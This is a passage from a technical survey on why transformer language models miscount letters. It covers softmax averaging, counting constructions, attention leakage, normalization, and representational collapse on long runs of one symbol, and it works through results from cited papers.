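To separate the two, they forced Llama 3.3 to read English as single bytes. Its scores rose on all the letter tasks except spelling. Swapping letters rose from 12.7 to 29.0 percent, and the containment question from 75.7 to 82.8. But its overall average fell to 39.4, because it did badly on most of the word tasks and sometimes produced garbled text in this unfamiliar format. They then replaced each English letter with an Amharic character, which kept the text in bytes but made the words unrecognizable. The average rose to 98.0, and the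 score for swapping letters rose to 98.3.

Separate bytes alone therefore don't explain the near-perfect scores. The model also had to avoid relying on patterns it had learned from English words, and perhaps from Latin letters read one byte at a time. Both kinds of pattern could affect letter counting in English, for instance if a model outputs the usual number for a familiar word. EXECUTE has no counting task either, so it can't show whether they do.

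## Why softmax attention delivers proportions instead of counts

A pure byte-level model can keep every letter separate through all its layers, but to answer a counting question it must still combine the letters into one number. Attention combines them by taking a weighted average. An average reflects a symbol's share of the string, and "10" and "1100" are both half ones and half zeros.

### The same average for different counts

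Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove that a transformer without position information and without a causal mask cannot tell these two strings apart. Take a string with $n_0$ zeros and $n_1$ ones. Let $s_{00}$ be the score between a zero and another zero, and $s_{01}$ the score between a zero and a one. The total weight that a zero gives to the ones is

$$\frac{n_1 e^{s_{01}}}{n_0 e^{s_{00}} + n_1 e^{s_{01}}} = \frac{e^{s_{01}}}{\frac{n_0}{n_1}\, e^{s_{00}} + e^{s_{01}}}.$$

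Only the ratio $n_0/n_1$ is left, and it is 1 for both "10" and "1100". The 0s in both strings therefore end up with identical vectors, as do the 1s. The MLP maps equal vectors to equal vectors, so the same thing happens in the next layer, and adding more layers doesn't help.

The same thing happens whenever one string is a repetition of another. Yehudai and colleagues point out that writing any string twice doubles every count but leaves every average unchanged. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) calls this property proportion invariance and concludes that such a transformer cannot recognize strings with an even number of a's. The string "ab" has one a and "abab" has two, yet the network must give both the same answer. This limit does not apply to questions about proportions, such as whether more than half of the letters are a's.

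A causal mask lets a transformer distinguish "10" from "1100", but only from the second layer on. After one layer, the third position of "1100" holds an average of two ones and a zero, and no position in "10" holds the same average. The mask doesn't help with a run of one symbol, because every position averages copies of the same vector. Without position information or a boundary token, 80 r's and 81 r's produce the same final vector.

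### Breaking the tie

A boundary token at the start of the string makes attention's output depend on the number of matches. Suppose a head gives the boundary token and every r the same high score, and gives every other token a score low enough that its weight is negligible. With $c$ r's, each of these $c+1$ tokens gets a weight of $1/(c+1)$. If some coordinate of the value vector is 1 for the boundary token and 0 for all other tokens, attention returns $1/(c+1)$ in that coordinate. A similar head that matches 1s instead of r's returns 1/2 for "10" and 1/3 for "1100".

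Position information works the same way if it marks a single position, and Yehudai and colleagues note that marking the last one is enough. The network can also use positions to work out the string's length, and multiplying a share by that length gives a count. But Barbero and colleagues argue that position information also makes counting harder to learn, because positions and the causal mask make the result depend on the order of the symbols. A count doesn't depend on order, so the model has to learn from examples to ignore it. The letters of "strawberry", for example, can be arranged in 604,800 ways, all with three r's. Barbero and colleagues did not test this argument separately.

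None of this is necessary if all strings have the same length. In UT Austin's practice task, every string has 20 characters, so a share of 0.15 always means a count of three. This is why the instructors can expect good accuracy from one layer without position information.

### A histogram of the string

Yehudai and colleagues describe two ways for a single attention head to solve query count. The first builds a histogram. Each symbol has its own coordinate, so the vector for r has a 1 in the r coordinate and 0 everywhere else. The head gives all positions the same score, so attention returns the average of the vectors. For "strawberry", the average has 0.3 in the r coordinate and 0.1 in the coordinate of each of the other seven letters.

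The MLP then has to pick out the right entry. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) gives a simple way to do this with one hidden neuron per symbol. The residual stream still contains the symbol at the current position. Each neuron takes its own symbol's share, adds 1 if its symbol is the current one, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. At an r in "strawberry", the r neuron gives 0.3 + 1 − 1 = 0.3, and the s neuron gives 0.1 + 0 − 1, which becomes 0.

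Multiplying 0.3 by the length, 10, gives the count. Yehudai and colleagues leave out this step by writing the histogram as a sum, but softmax with equal scores returns a mean. For any single length, the factor is a constant that the MLP's weights can include, so their theorem still shows that a suitable network exists for each length, but not that one network works for all lengths. Such a network would have to work out the length and multiply it by the proportion, and a standard MLP can only approximate the product of two varying numbers. The proportions for neighboring counts also get closer together as the string grows, from 0.1 apart at 10 characters to 0.001 apart at 1,000.

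The histogram needs at least one dimension per symbol because a space with $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ mutually perpendicular vectors. With more symbols, some vectors overlap, so copies of one symbol change the measured count of another. With 256 symbols in 128 dimensions, for example, at least one pair must overlap by 0.06 or more. A hundred copies of one symbol in that pair then shift the count of the other by at least 6.

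To see whether this threshold matters in practice, Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on strings of 50, 100 or 200 symbols, and tested them on strings of the same lengths. The alphabets had 16 to 512 symbols. The error relative to the expected count rose as the alphabet grew, until the models did no better than a program that always guesses the average count. Adding dimensions, layers or attention heads delayed this but did not prevent it.

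The decline that Yehudai and colleagues describe is gradual, although they speak of a sharp transition where the alphabet becomes larger than the dimension. All models trained for the same number of steps, so those with larger alphabets were trained on fewer questions about each symbol, which may account for part of the decline.

### Counting through the weight of one match

The second construction, CountAttend, needs far fewer dimensions, only somewhat more than the logarithm of the alphabet size. The last token is the query, and it gives a high score to every token identical to it, including itself, and a score of 0 to all others. With $c$ matches, each match gets a weight of about $1/c$. A positional mark on the last token lets the network extract this weight. For "strawberry" with an r appended as the query, the weight is about 1/4.

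The MLP must then turn 1/4 into 4. Yehudai and colleagues build an MLP that does this with four hidden neurons for every possible count, so a string of up to 1,000 characters needs 4,000 neurons. Their proof that the width of any such MLP must grow in proportion to the length contains an error. It relies on the claim that the curve $1/x$ bends too much for a straight line to cover more than a few neighboring counts. But a straight line through the correct values for 90 and 100 is never off by more than 0.27 in between, so rounding gives the right answer for all eleven counts. Lines can cover longer stretches as the counts get larger, so the necessary width grows only with about the square root of the length. For 1,000 characters that is roughly 30 neurons, which is small for an MLP in a language model.

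The width is therefore a weaker obstacle than Yehudai and colleagues suggest. A more serious obstacle is that the MLP's inputs are so close together. The attention weights for 3 and 4 matches differ by 0.083, but those for 80 and 81 differ by only 0.00015, and the MLP needs large weights of its own to scale this difference back up to 1.

### Comparing symbols or keeping an inventory

Behrens and colleagues studied which of these methods small networks learn. They trained one-layer transformers, without position information or a causal mask, on strings of 10 symbols from an alphabet of 32. The models had to label each symbol with how many times it appears in the string, so "ABDDBB" becomes 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. They distinguish two strategies. In relation-based counting, attention compares each symbol with all the others, and the MLP only has to read one number. In inventory-based counting, attention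 mixes the symbols, and the MLP has a neuron for every symbol in the alphabet, as in the histogram.

With a boundary token, networks with softmax came close to 100 percent accuracy using only one or two hidden neurons, provided the embedding had more dimensions than the alphabet had symbols. Without the token, they needed at least about as many hidden neurons as symbols. When Behrens and colleagues removed softmax, a single hidden neuron was enough even without a boundary token, because the raw scores add up and each match raises the total. Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so a signal shared by all symbols comes out the same for every string.

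The trained networks used the boundary token much as the theory predicts. In one network with 99.9 percent accuracy, the weight on this token tracked the count, and the MLP's output depended on little else. But training had reversed the scores, giving matching symbols low weights and different symbols high ones, so more matches left more weight for the boundary token.

One hidden neuron is far fewer than CountAttend uses, but CountAttend outputs the count as a single number. The networks of Behrens and colleagues instead have a separate output for each possible count, and the output with the highest score gives the answer. Those outputs convert $1/c$ to $c$, and the network needs more of them as the largest possible count grows.

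Softmax did far worse in an earlier experiment. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) trained a standard one-layer transformer to report how often each cell's color occurred in a grid. It was right only 25 to 32 percent of the time. After they removed softmax and layer normalization and simplified the MLP, it was right every time, even on grids far larger than those in training. In a grid with three cells of color 6, each of those cells gave all three a weight of about 0.23, for a total of about 0.7, which the rest of the network only had to multiply by a constant to get the count. With softmax, the three weights would be 1/3 each, and their total would be 1 however many cells shared the color. Layer normalization was probably not the main cause of the failure on grids of the trained sizes, because accuracy on the 6-by-6 grids was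 still at least 97 percent when it was restored without softmax.

Ouellette and colleagues conclude that standard transformers cannot learn to count in a way that generalizes, but their test of one layer without a boundary token doesn't support so broad a claim. Behrens and colleagues got 99.5 percent accuracy from one layer with softmax and no boundary token, most likely because their strings always had 10 symbols, so a symbol's proportion determined its count. Ouellette and colleagues trained on grids of 1 to 36 cells, where one third could mean 3 cells out of 9 or 12 out of 36.

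Softmax has the advantage of reducing errors from overlapping vectors, because it can make the weights of non-matching symbols very small. Behrens and colleagues calculate that their task needs 29 dimensions for 32 symbols with plain averaging, even if the vectors are arranged as well as possible. With softmax and pairwise comparison, their formula gives 8 dimensions for 32 symbols and 11 for 256. The number of dimensions doesn't have to match the size of the alphabet, as long as attention can separate matches from everything else.

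### Attention that leaks to other characters

That separation is never perfect, because softmax gives some weight to every position. Suppose matching characters have a score that is higher by $g$ than the score of the others, and the string contains $c$ matches and $k$ other characters. If the network takes the weight $\alpha$ of one match and inverts it, it gets

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{c\,e^{g} + k}{e^{g}} = c + k\,e^{-g}.$$

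Each non-matching character adds $e^{-g}$ to the count. For a gap of 5 this is only 0.0067, but the additions accumulate. With three true matches, the result is:

| Other characters | Inferred count | Share of attention on the three matches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.1 | 96% |
| 75 | 3.5 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 70.4 | 4% |

Rounding gives the right answer with up to 74 other characters. If the network has access to the length, it can subtract the expected leakage, and if the length never changes, it can learn the correction as a constant. But leakage also makes neighboring counts harder to distinguish. With 1,000 other characters, the weights for three and four matches differ by about 0.01, a ninth of the difference without leakage.

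Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that attention must spread out in this way as inputs grow. If the highest and lowest scores in a string of $n$ tokens differ by at most $\delta$, the weight of every token lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$. With $\delta = 5$, no token in a string of 10,000 can have a weight above 1.5 percent. They also show that the scores of a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary, such as a character-level model, always stay within fixed limits, so every head that attends to the whole input must eventually spread its attention.

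How soon this happens depends on the size of $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two subword models, Gemma 2B and 7B, on a file of program code with about 4,000 tokens. The averages were 5.7 and 5.8, so a gap of 5 is realistic for an ordinary head. But the largest value in Gemma 2B was 14.8, and with a gap that large, leakage would reach half a count only after more than a million other characters. The proof guarantees that attention eventually spreads out, but not that it does so within the lengths people use. These measurements also don't show what gap a head would have while counting letters. The gap between matching and other characters cannot exceed the full spread of scores, and may be much smaller.

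Veličković and colleagues also trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. Accuracy was 98.6 percent with 16 items, 53.8 percent with 1,024 and 12.4 percent with 16,384. Finding one item requires attention to concentrate on it. CountAttend is similarly vulnerable because it needs nearly all attention on the matches, while the histogram avoids this problem because it already gives every position the same weight.

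CountAttend can avoid the problem if the gap grows with the length. Yehudai and colleagues calculate that, for perpendicular symbol vectors, a gap of $\ln(2n)$ keeps the leakage below half a count. That gap is 7.6 for 1,000 characters and 14.5 for a million. Veličković and colleagues mention earlier models that multiply all scores by the logarithm of the length, which would make the gap grow with the length. Their own method sharpens attention when it is spread out, but with 1,024 items it raised accuracy only from 53.8 to 57.7 percent. They also list types of attention that don't spread out in this way because their weights don't have to sum to one, but these make it harder to rank items by importance.

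### Alphabet size and length in character-level models

The limits that depend on alphabet size hardly affect a character-level model. Even a small byte-level model may have 512 dimensions, twice as many as the histogram needs.

Yehudai and colleagues also prove a general lower bound on the counting error, which doesn't depend on the method a network uses. For a string with $N$ copies of one symbol followed by a query, the error can be at least

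$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{(H K_1 K_2)^{L} R}{m^{1/d} - 1},$$

where $m$ is the number of symbols, $d$ the number of dimensions, $H$ the number of heads per layer and $L$ the number of layers. $R$ limits the length of the embedding vectors, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ limit how much the value matrices and MLPs can magnify differences. The bound is informative only when the second term is smaller than the first.

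A larger alphabet increases $m^{1/d}$ and strengthens the bound, while more dimensions bring it closer to 1 and weaken the bound. Yehudai and colleagues mistakenly write that $m^{1/d}$ approaches 1 as the alphabet grows. For 256 byte values and 512 dimensions, $m^{1/d}$ is 1.011, and the second term is about 92 times $(HK_1K_2)^L R$. Even if all these constants are 1, the bound is negative for runs of up to 183 characters. With eight heads, six layers and the other constants still at 1, it is negative for runs of up to about 48 million characters. The bound would become a serious restriction if the model had only about eight dimensions, but no practical language model has so few.

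The argument about alphabet size may again apply to some extent in hierarchical byte-level models, since there are far more possible patches than bytes. Even in a pure byte-level model, the vectors in later layers also reflect position and neighboring letters, so the model has to keep each character's identity separate from that information.

Counting gets harder as strings get longer, however small the alphabet is. In the histogram, the difference between neighboring counts shrinks in proportion to the length, and in CountAttend the leakage grows with the number of other characters. When Behrens and colleagues increased the length of their strings from 10 to 30 without training the networks for longer, accuracy fell even in networks large enough to solve the task. Yehudai and colleagues saw similar results when they asked four small subword models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B,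 how often a number occurred in a list. Errors grew as the lists went from 5 to 30 items, even though the lists contained only two, four or eight different numbers, far fewer than the models have dimensions.

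## How weight size and normalization limit the highest reliable count

With a boundary token, attention's output depends on the number of matches, but neighboring counts still give nearly the same output. Enlarging these small differences takes large weights. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) calculate how large the weights must be to count up to a given maximum, and how layer normalization changes the result.

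### A layer that counts spaces

The model reads a sentence one character at a time and must report the number of spaces. All letters share one embedding, so an input consists of $n$ spaces, $m$ letters and a boundary token at the end, where $n + m$ is at most $L$. A single attention head computes a weighted average for the boundary token. Its count is the dot product of this average with a learned vector $w$, rounded to the nearest whole number. The model counts reliably up to $L$ if the unrounded number differs from $n$ by less than 1/2 for every allowed combination of spaces and letters.

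The model has one layer, one head, no MLP, no position information and no residual stream, and its query, key and value matrices leave every vector unchanged. It is far simpler than any character-level language model, so the proofs describe one step of the computation in isolation.

Let $\gamma$ be the attention weight on the boundary token divided by the weight on one space. In a string of $n$ spaces without letters, the spaces together receive the share

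$$\frac{n}{n+\gamma}.$$

Each further space adds less to this share than the one before. In the simplest construction, a letter gets the same attention weight as a space but adds nothing to the read-out, which multiplies the share of the spaces by $\gamma$. The prediction is then

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\gamma n}{n+m+\gamma}.$$

This is always slightly too low when there are spaces to count, and the error is largest for a string of $L$ spaces, where it is $L^2/(L+\gamma)$. For a maximum length of 100, the predictions are:

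| Spaces, with no letters | γ = 1,000 | γ = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.90 | 9.995 |
| 50 | 47.6 | 49.88 |
| 100 | 90.9 | 99.50 |

With $\gamma = 20{,}000$, every prediction rounds to the right count. With $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the predictions round correctly only up to 22 spaces.

When $\gamma$ is much larger than $L$, the largest error is about $L^2/\gamma$. Keeping it below 1/2 requires a $\gamma$ of about $2L^2$, so doubling the length quadruples the required $\gamma$. The required $\gamma$ is smaller if the read-out multiplies by slightly more than $\gamma$. Small counts then come out a little too high and large ones a little too low, and a $\gamma$ of about 3,430 is enough for length 100.

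No linear read-out can avoid the quadratic growth, however. Shaffy and colleagues prove this by comparing the predictions for 0, $L$ and some count $j$ in between. A linear read-out can stretch or shift the curve $n/(n+\gamma)$, but it can't straighten it. If it is right at both ends, it is too high in the middle, and at least one of the three predictions must be off by

$$\frac{j(L-j)}{2(j+\gamma)}$$

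or more. For $L = 100$, $j = 50$ and $\gamma = 1{,}000$, this is 1.19. Correct rounding up to 100 is impossible unless $\gamma$ exceeds 2,450.

The problem comes from strings of different lengths. If $n + m$ is the same for every string and spaces and letters get equal weight, the denominator $n + m + \gamma$ is constant. Each space then adds the same amount, so a suitable read-out gives the exact count for any $\gamma$.

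### From a segment to an arc

A vector's norm is its length. Shaffy and colleagues put the same upper limit on the norm of each learned vector and ask how high this limit must be for correct counting. They set a limit because training methods often restrain weights and number formats limit the values that a model can store.

Without normalization, the averages for strings of spaces lie on a straight segment from the boundary token's embedding to the space's embedding. The average for $n$ spaces lies a fraction $n/(n+\gamma)$ of the way along. With $\gamma = 20{,}000$, even 100 spaces cover only 0.5 percent of the segment, so each added space moves the average by nearly the same amount. The read-out must then multiply these steps by 20,000. This factor is the dot product of two learned vectors, $w$ and the space's embedding, so each needs a norm of only about 141, the square root of 20,000.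 The factor grows with $L^2$, so the required norm grows with $L$.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and rescales the result to a fixed length. Shaffy and colleagues call it bare if it has no learned parameters. Post-normalization applies this step to the output of attention, keeping only the vector's direction. Discarding the length doesn't necessarily erase the count, because it also cancels softmax's division by the total weight. Dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction.

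What remains is the direction of $A + nC$, where $A$ comes from the boundary token and $C$ from a single space. Every space adds the same step $C$, and the rescaling moves the resulting points from a straight line onto an arc, where the count is an angle. If $A$ and $C$ are perpendicular and $\omega$ is the length of $C$ divided by the length of $A$, a suitable read-out gives

$$\hat{y} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2 n^2}}.$$

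With $\omega = 0.001$, the prediction for 100 spaces is again 99.50, but the magnification is only $1/\omega = 1{,}000$. On the segment, the divisor is proportional to $1 + n/\gamma$, so it increases by 10 percent when $n/\gamma = 0.1$. On the arc, $\omega n$ is squared, so the divisor increases by only about 0.5 percent when $\omega n = 0.1$. The model can therefore use a longer stretch of the arc before the steps become too unequal, and the magnification only has to grow as $L^{3/2}$.

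Bare post-normalization still needs larger weights than no normalization, because the normalized vector has a fixed length and $w$ has to supply all the magnification. In most models, layer normalization has a learned gain, which multiplies each coordinate by its own factor. The gain and $w$ can share the magnification, so the required norm falls to the order of $L^{3/4}$. For sequences of length 100 in 16 dimensions, the constructions need norms of about 59 without normalization, 250 with bare post-normalization and 19 with a learned gain.

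Pre-normalization rescales the embeddings before attention. Without a learned gain and bias, it gives all embeddings the same norm, which limits the attention scores and keeps $\gamma$ at or below $e^{2\sqrt{d}}$ in $d$ dimensions. Beyond some input length, no read-out of a single number can then give correct counts, however large its weights. The bounds place this cap between 27 and 110 characters in 16 dimensions and between about 1,490 and 5,960 in 64 dimensions. A learned gain and bias remove the cap, as do the learned query and key matrices in practical transformers, so it is unlikely to explain errors in those models.

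The table compares the variants at a fixed dimension. The last column gives the length that the constructions guarantee in 16 dimensions when no norm may exceed 1,000.

| Attention and normalization | Required norm grows with | Factor for strings ten times as long | Guaranteed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, post-normalization with learned gain | $L^{3/4}$ | 5.6 | 20,000 |
| Softmax, no normalization | $L$ | 10 | 1,705 |
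| Softmax, pre-normalization with learned gain and bias | $L$ | 10 | not calculated |
| Softmax, bare post-normalization | $L^{3/2}$ | 32 | 251 |
| Softmax, bare pre-normalization | finite cap | no norm suffices beyond the cap | at most 110 |
| Linear attention, no normalization | constant | 1 | unlimited |

### Attention without softmax

The linear attention in the last row uses the raw scores as weights, without making them sum to one. Each space therefore adds the same vector to the output, so the points for successive counts lie along a line, the same distance apart however high the count. In 16 dimensions, vectors with norms of at most 2 are enough to count exactly at any length.

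This agrees with Ouellette and colleagues, whose network without softmax and layer normalization stayed correct even on grids of 100 by 100 cells. They blame both operations for rescaling values, which discards absolute quantities. When they restored normalization after attention, but not softmax, accuracy stayed high on grids of the trained sizes but fell to 80.9 percent on 10-by-10 grids and 46.0 percent on 12-by-12 grids. When they restored it after the feed-forward part instead, accuracy on those larger grids was 40.5 and 28.0 percent.

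Ouellette and colleagues also examined how the network preserved the count through normalization. On the 12-by-12 grids, predictions were mostly right when the vector entering normalization had a standard deviation near 0.001 and mostly wrong when it was higher. The researchers conclude that the network had learned to give its vectors a fixed standard deviation, so that normalization always divided by the same number, and that this method failed for larger counts.

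The explanation may be slightly different. Implementations of layer normalization add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. A standard deviation of 0.001 means a variance of $10^{-6}$. If $\epsilon$ had the common value of $10^{-5}$, it would be ten times the variance, and normalization would divide by nearly the same number whatever the exact spread. The network may therefore have nearly disabled normalization by keeping its vectors small, until larger counts made them too big for this to work.

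The theory of Shaffy and colleagues also fits this result. They prove that with post-normalization, linear attention can no longer count exactly with fixed weights, and the required norm grows as it does with softmax. Post-normalization therefore makes counting harder for linear attention, but with a learned gain it makes counting easier for softmax attention, because it replaces the segment with an arc. Ouellette and colleagues did not test the softmax case, since they restored normalization only in networks without softmax.

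### Why normalization helps with odd and even

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) found that normalization helps with PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it gives the right answer for strings of every length. The first attention layer computes $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of 1s and $n$ is the length including a boundary token. An MLP then marks position $k$, and the second attention layer checks whether that position is odd or even.

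The final score $s$ is positive for odd counts and negative for even ones, so the model is always right, but the score's magnitude shrinks as $1/n^2$. At $n = 100$, the model gives the right answer a probability of only about 0.50004 if the free constant in the construction is 1.

Layer normalization can remove this weakness. If one coordinate of a vector holds $s$, another holds $-s$ and the rest are 0, normalization rescales $s$ to a large number of fixed size with the same sign. Losing the original size does no harm in PARITY, where the answer depends only on the sign. Ouellette and colleagues' network encoded its answer in the size, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

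The repair works fully only if $\epsilon$ is zero. With a positive $\epsilon$, normalization still improves the model's confidence, but that confidence falls as strings get longer. Shaffy and colleagues also set $\epsilon$ to zero, so their rates for normalized models are idealized.

Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) offer some support from trained models in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*. They trained small transformers to list the symbols missing from a string, find the largest item in a set, or continue a sequence of nested brackets. Models that normalized attention's output generally did better on strings longer than those in training. Attention averages over the string, so each symbol contributes less as the string grows, and normalization can restore the size of that contribution. But none of these tasks requires a total, so the improvement may not carry over to counting.

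Chiang and Cholak could not get a transformer to learn PARITY, even when they varied many training settings. Their hand-built solution fails after even a tiny change to the one weight that computes $k/n$. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) generalizes this observation to functions whose answer changes when almost any single symbol changes. Transformers can compute such functions, but on long inputs, slightly different weights tend to give a much less sensitive function. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes a four-layer transformer that computes PARITY without normalization, and proves that one layer is not enough.

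A character-level model that writes its counts as digits must in effect solve PARITY to always get the last digit right, because that digit shows whether the count is odd or even. Training a model to output the count as a single number may be easier, because predicting 79 instead of 80 is then only slightly wrong, while being off by one makes an odd-or-even answer completely wrong.

### One number or one class per count

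A read-out can also choose the count with the highest score, as in Behrens and colleagues' networks. Shaffy and colleagues prove that such a classifier can count up to any length with weights of bounded norm, wherever normalization is placed. The cap on bare pre-normalization also does not apply to it.

In strings of spaces without normalization, for example, the count $n$ has the position $t_n = n/(n+\gamma)$ on the segment. The classifier can give each candidate count $c$ the score

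$$t_n^2 - (t_n - t_c)^2,$$

which is highest when $c = n$. The positions get closer together as counts rise, but they stay in the same order. A read-out of one number has to restore equal distances between them, whereas a classifier only has to find the nearest one.

A classifier needs a separate vector for every count, so its storage grows at least in proportion to $L$. In these constructions, the difference between the best and second-best scores also falls with $L^3$ or $L^4$, and once it is small enough, rounding errors can change the answer.

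A character-level language model chooses among digits instead of whole counts, so for counts above 9 neither of the two read-outs describes it exactly.

### What training reaches

Shaffy and colleagues trained both read-outs with softmax attention, bare post-normalization and 16 dimensions. They used L-BFGS, an optimization method suited to small problems, and checked every combination of spaces and letters. The read-out of one number passed at all lengths up to 1,000, and its norm grew with the length. It placed all counts from 0 to 1,000 on an arc of 0.0002 radians, where the steps are almost equal.

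The classifier spread the same counts over 1.7 radians and kept every class vector below a norm of 7. But the smallest gap between the winning class and the runner-up fell from about $10^{-3}$ at length 100 to $10^{-6}$ at length 1,000. At length 1,000, only one of three training runs passed the full check, and the other two got 99.99 and 99.8 percent of the inputs right.

The classifier's small norms are somewhat misleading because they leave out a learned factor that multiplies all scores. Training succeeded only when Shaffy and colleagues added this factor, which averaged about 350,000 at length 1,000. Omitting it is legitimate when only the choice of the highest score matters, because the factor doesn't affect that choice. But a language model needs clear differences in probability to learn from its errors and to answer consistently when it samples its output. Without the factor, a score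 gap of $10^{-6}$ would give two neighboring counts almost the same probability.

In another experiment, they limited the norm of every learned vector and searched for the greatest length at which the read-out of one number still worked. They plotted this length against the norm limit on logarithmic scales, where the slope gives the exponent. The exponent was 1.00 without normalization and 0.68 with bare post-normalization, close to the predicted 1 and 2/3. With a learned gain it was also 1.00, although the theory predicts 4/3.

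That last exponent remains unresolved. At every norm limit from 100 upward, the learned gain reached at least ten times the length of either alternative, but training still missed solutions that exist. At a limit of 1,000, it reached length 10,000, although the construction guarantees 20,000. At 3,000, it again reached 10,000, where the construction guarantees 86,535 but the search only included strings of up to 20,000 characters. Consecutive test lengths also often differed by a factor of two or more, so any slope fitted to the five norm limits is imprecise.

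Training with Adam, a gradient method used for language models, was much harder. Without normalization, models with a maximum length of 250 produced outputs that rounded to the correct count on about 99 percent of unseen inputs after 20 million updates, but only one of six runs kept every error below 1/2. At length 500, accuracy was 97 to 98 percent after 100 million updates. The norms grew large enough early on, but $\gamma$ lagged behind. Because $\gamma$ is the exponential of a difference between attention scores, it doesn't require especially large weights. But training has to coordinate several vectors to produce it, so the norms alone don't show how high a trained model can count.

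In large language models, high counts are also crowded together. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found that in two models with about 30 billion parameters, the internal vectors for neighboring counts were three to six times closer together at high counts than at low ones. Shaffy and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, a subword model, when they gave it lists of 256 single-token items. In its last layer, neighboring counts from 91 to 100 were less than half as far apart as those from 1 to 10.

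They also trained linear probes, which predict the count from the model's internal vectors. The smallest probe norm that gave 50 percent accuracy averaged about 1,200, and the smallest that gave 60 percent averaged about 1,540. This matches the idea that separating crowded counts takes large read-out weights, but only up to a point. Probes with no restraint on their weights had even larger norms but were less accurate than the best restrained ones.

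The crowding in Qwen3-4B must have at least one cause that the crowding on the segment does not. All its lists had the same length, and the one-layer model with equal weights gives equal steps for strings of equal length. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with many attention heads, MLPs and position information, any of which could change the spacing.

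## Representational collapse on long runs of one symbol

In a long run of one symbol, each further copy changes the model's final vector less than the one before. Computers also round every number they store. Large read-out weights can magnify a small difference between two vectors, but if rounding makes the final vectors for 80 r's and 81 r's identical, no read-out can give the two strings different answers. Barbero and colleagues call this representational collapse and prove that, under certain assumptions, it must happen once strings are long enough.

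### One more copy of the last symbol

Their theorem is about two strings, the second of which has one more copy of the last symbol. Examples are "rrrr" and "rrrrr", or "strawberr" and "strawberrr". Let $v_n$ be the final vector at the end of the first string, which has $n$ symbols, and $v^*_{n+1}$ the final vector at the end of the second. Then for any positive number $\varepsilon$, however small, all sufficiently long strings satisfy

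$$\lVert v_n - v^*_{n+1} \rVert_1 < \varepsilon,$$

where the norm adds up the absolute differences between the coordinates.

The proof starts with the first attention layer. Because of the causal mask, the symbols that the strings share have the same vectors in both, so only the two last positions need comparing. Both hold the same symbol and therefore start with the same vector and the same query. Let $\alpha_i$ be the attention weights at the end of the first string and $\alpha^*_i$ those at the end of the second. If no value vector is longer than 1, the two attention outputs differ by at most

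$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\alpha_i - \alpha^*_i| + \alpha^*_{n+1}.$$

The last term is the weight on the added copy, and the sum measures how much the other weights change when it is added. If attention weights all positions equally, the sum and the last term each equal $1/(n+1)$, so the outputs differ by at most 0.04 for 50 symbols and 0.002 for 1,000. The MLP and the later layers can magnify this difference, but only by a limited factor in a given network, so it still becomes negligible when the string is long enough.

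The proof requires attention scores to stay within fixed limits, because otherwise softmax could keep a large weight on the added copy. Veličković and colleagues showed that standard transformers with a finite vocabulary meet this condition. The proof also requires both strings to end in the same symbol, because the residual stream carries the last symbol's vector to the top of the network. If one string ended in r and the other in y, that vector alone could make their final representations differ.

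The third assumption is that positional information fades with distance. In the longer string, the last symbol is one place further from every earlier symbol that the strings share, which could change every score. If positional information fades, only the scores of nearby symbols change noticeably, and their combined weight shrinks as the string grows. Without this assumption, the weights can keep differing. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, the scores are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on in one case and 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on in the other, and the total difference between the weights stays at 0.92 however long the string is.

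Real models may not meet this third assumption. Many use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Barbero and colleagues took the claim that RoPE fades with distance from the paper that introduced RoPE, and they acknowledge later work showing that this holds only under specific conditions. They also tested single layers with random vectors, both with several position schemes and without position information. The final vectors converged in every case, but results from untrained layers are weak evidence about trained ones.

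For runs of one symbol, the assumption is unnecessary. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove that when a fixed text is followed by $n$ copies of one token, the vector at the last copy converges, as $n$ grows, to the vector of a single copy with nothing before it. The fixed text gets a shrinking share of attention, and the other vectors being averaged are nearly identical, so it hardly matters how position divides the weight among them. The proof requires only that positional information is bounded and acts on queries and keys alone, which is true of RoPE. In LLaMA-2, a subword model, they compared the first attention layer's output for a lone token, such as "cat", with its output after a short prefix and up to 500 copies of that token. The two outputs clearly approached each other within that range.

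Neither theorem covers models that add a position vector to each character's embedding, as the UT Austin model does. In such a model, the last characters of the two strings start with different vectors, and the residual stream can carry this difference to the read-out. If a run always starts at the same place, the position of its last character determines the count.

### Where rounding merges two counts

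Both theorems describe what happens in the limit. The length at which a particular model can no longer separate two counts depends on its number format. Many language models run in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, or two to three decimal digits. The spacing between neighboring bf16 numbers grows with their size, from 1/32,768 between 1/256 and 1/128 to 1/256 between 1/2 and 1.

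Take again the attention head that gives the same weight to a boundary token and to each of $n$ r's. It can return either the boundary token's share, $1/(n+1)$, or the r's share, $n/(n+1)$. In exact arithmetic the two results are equally informative, because they always add up to 1. One more r changes either of them by

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

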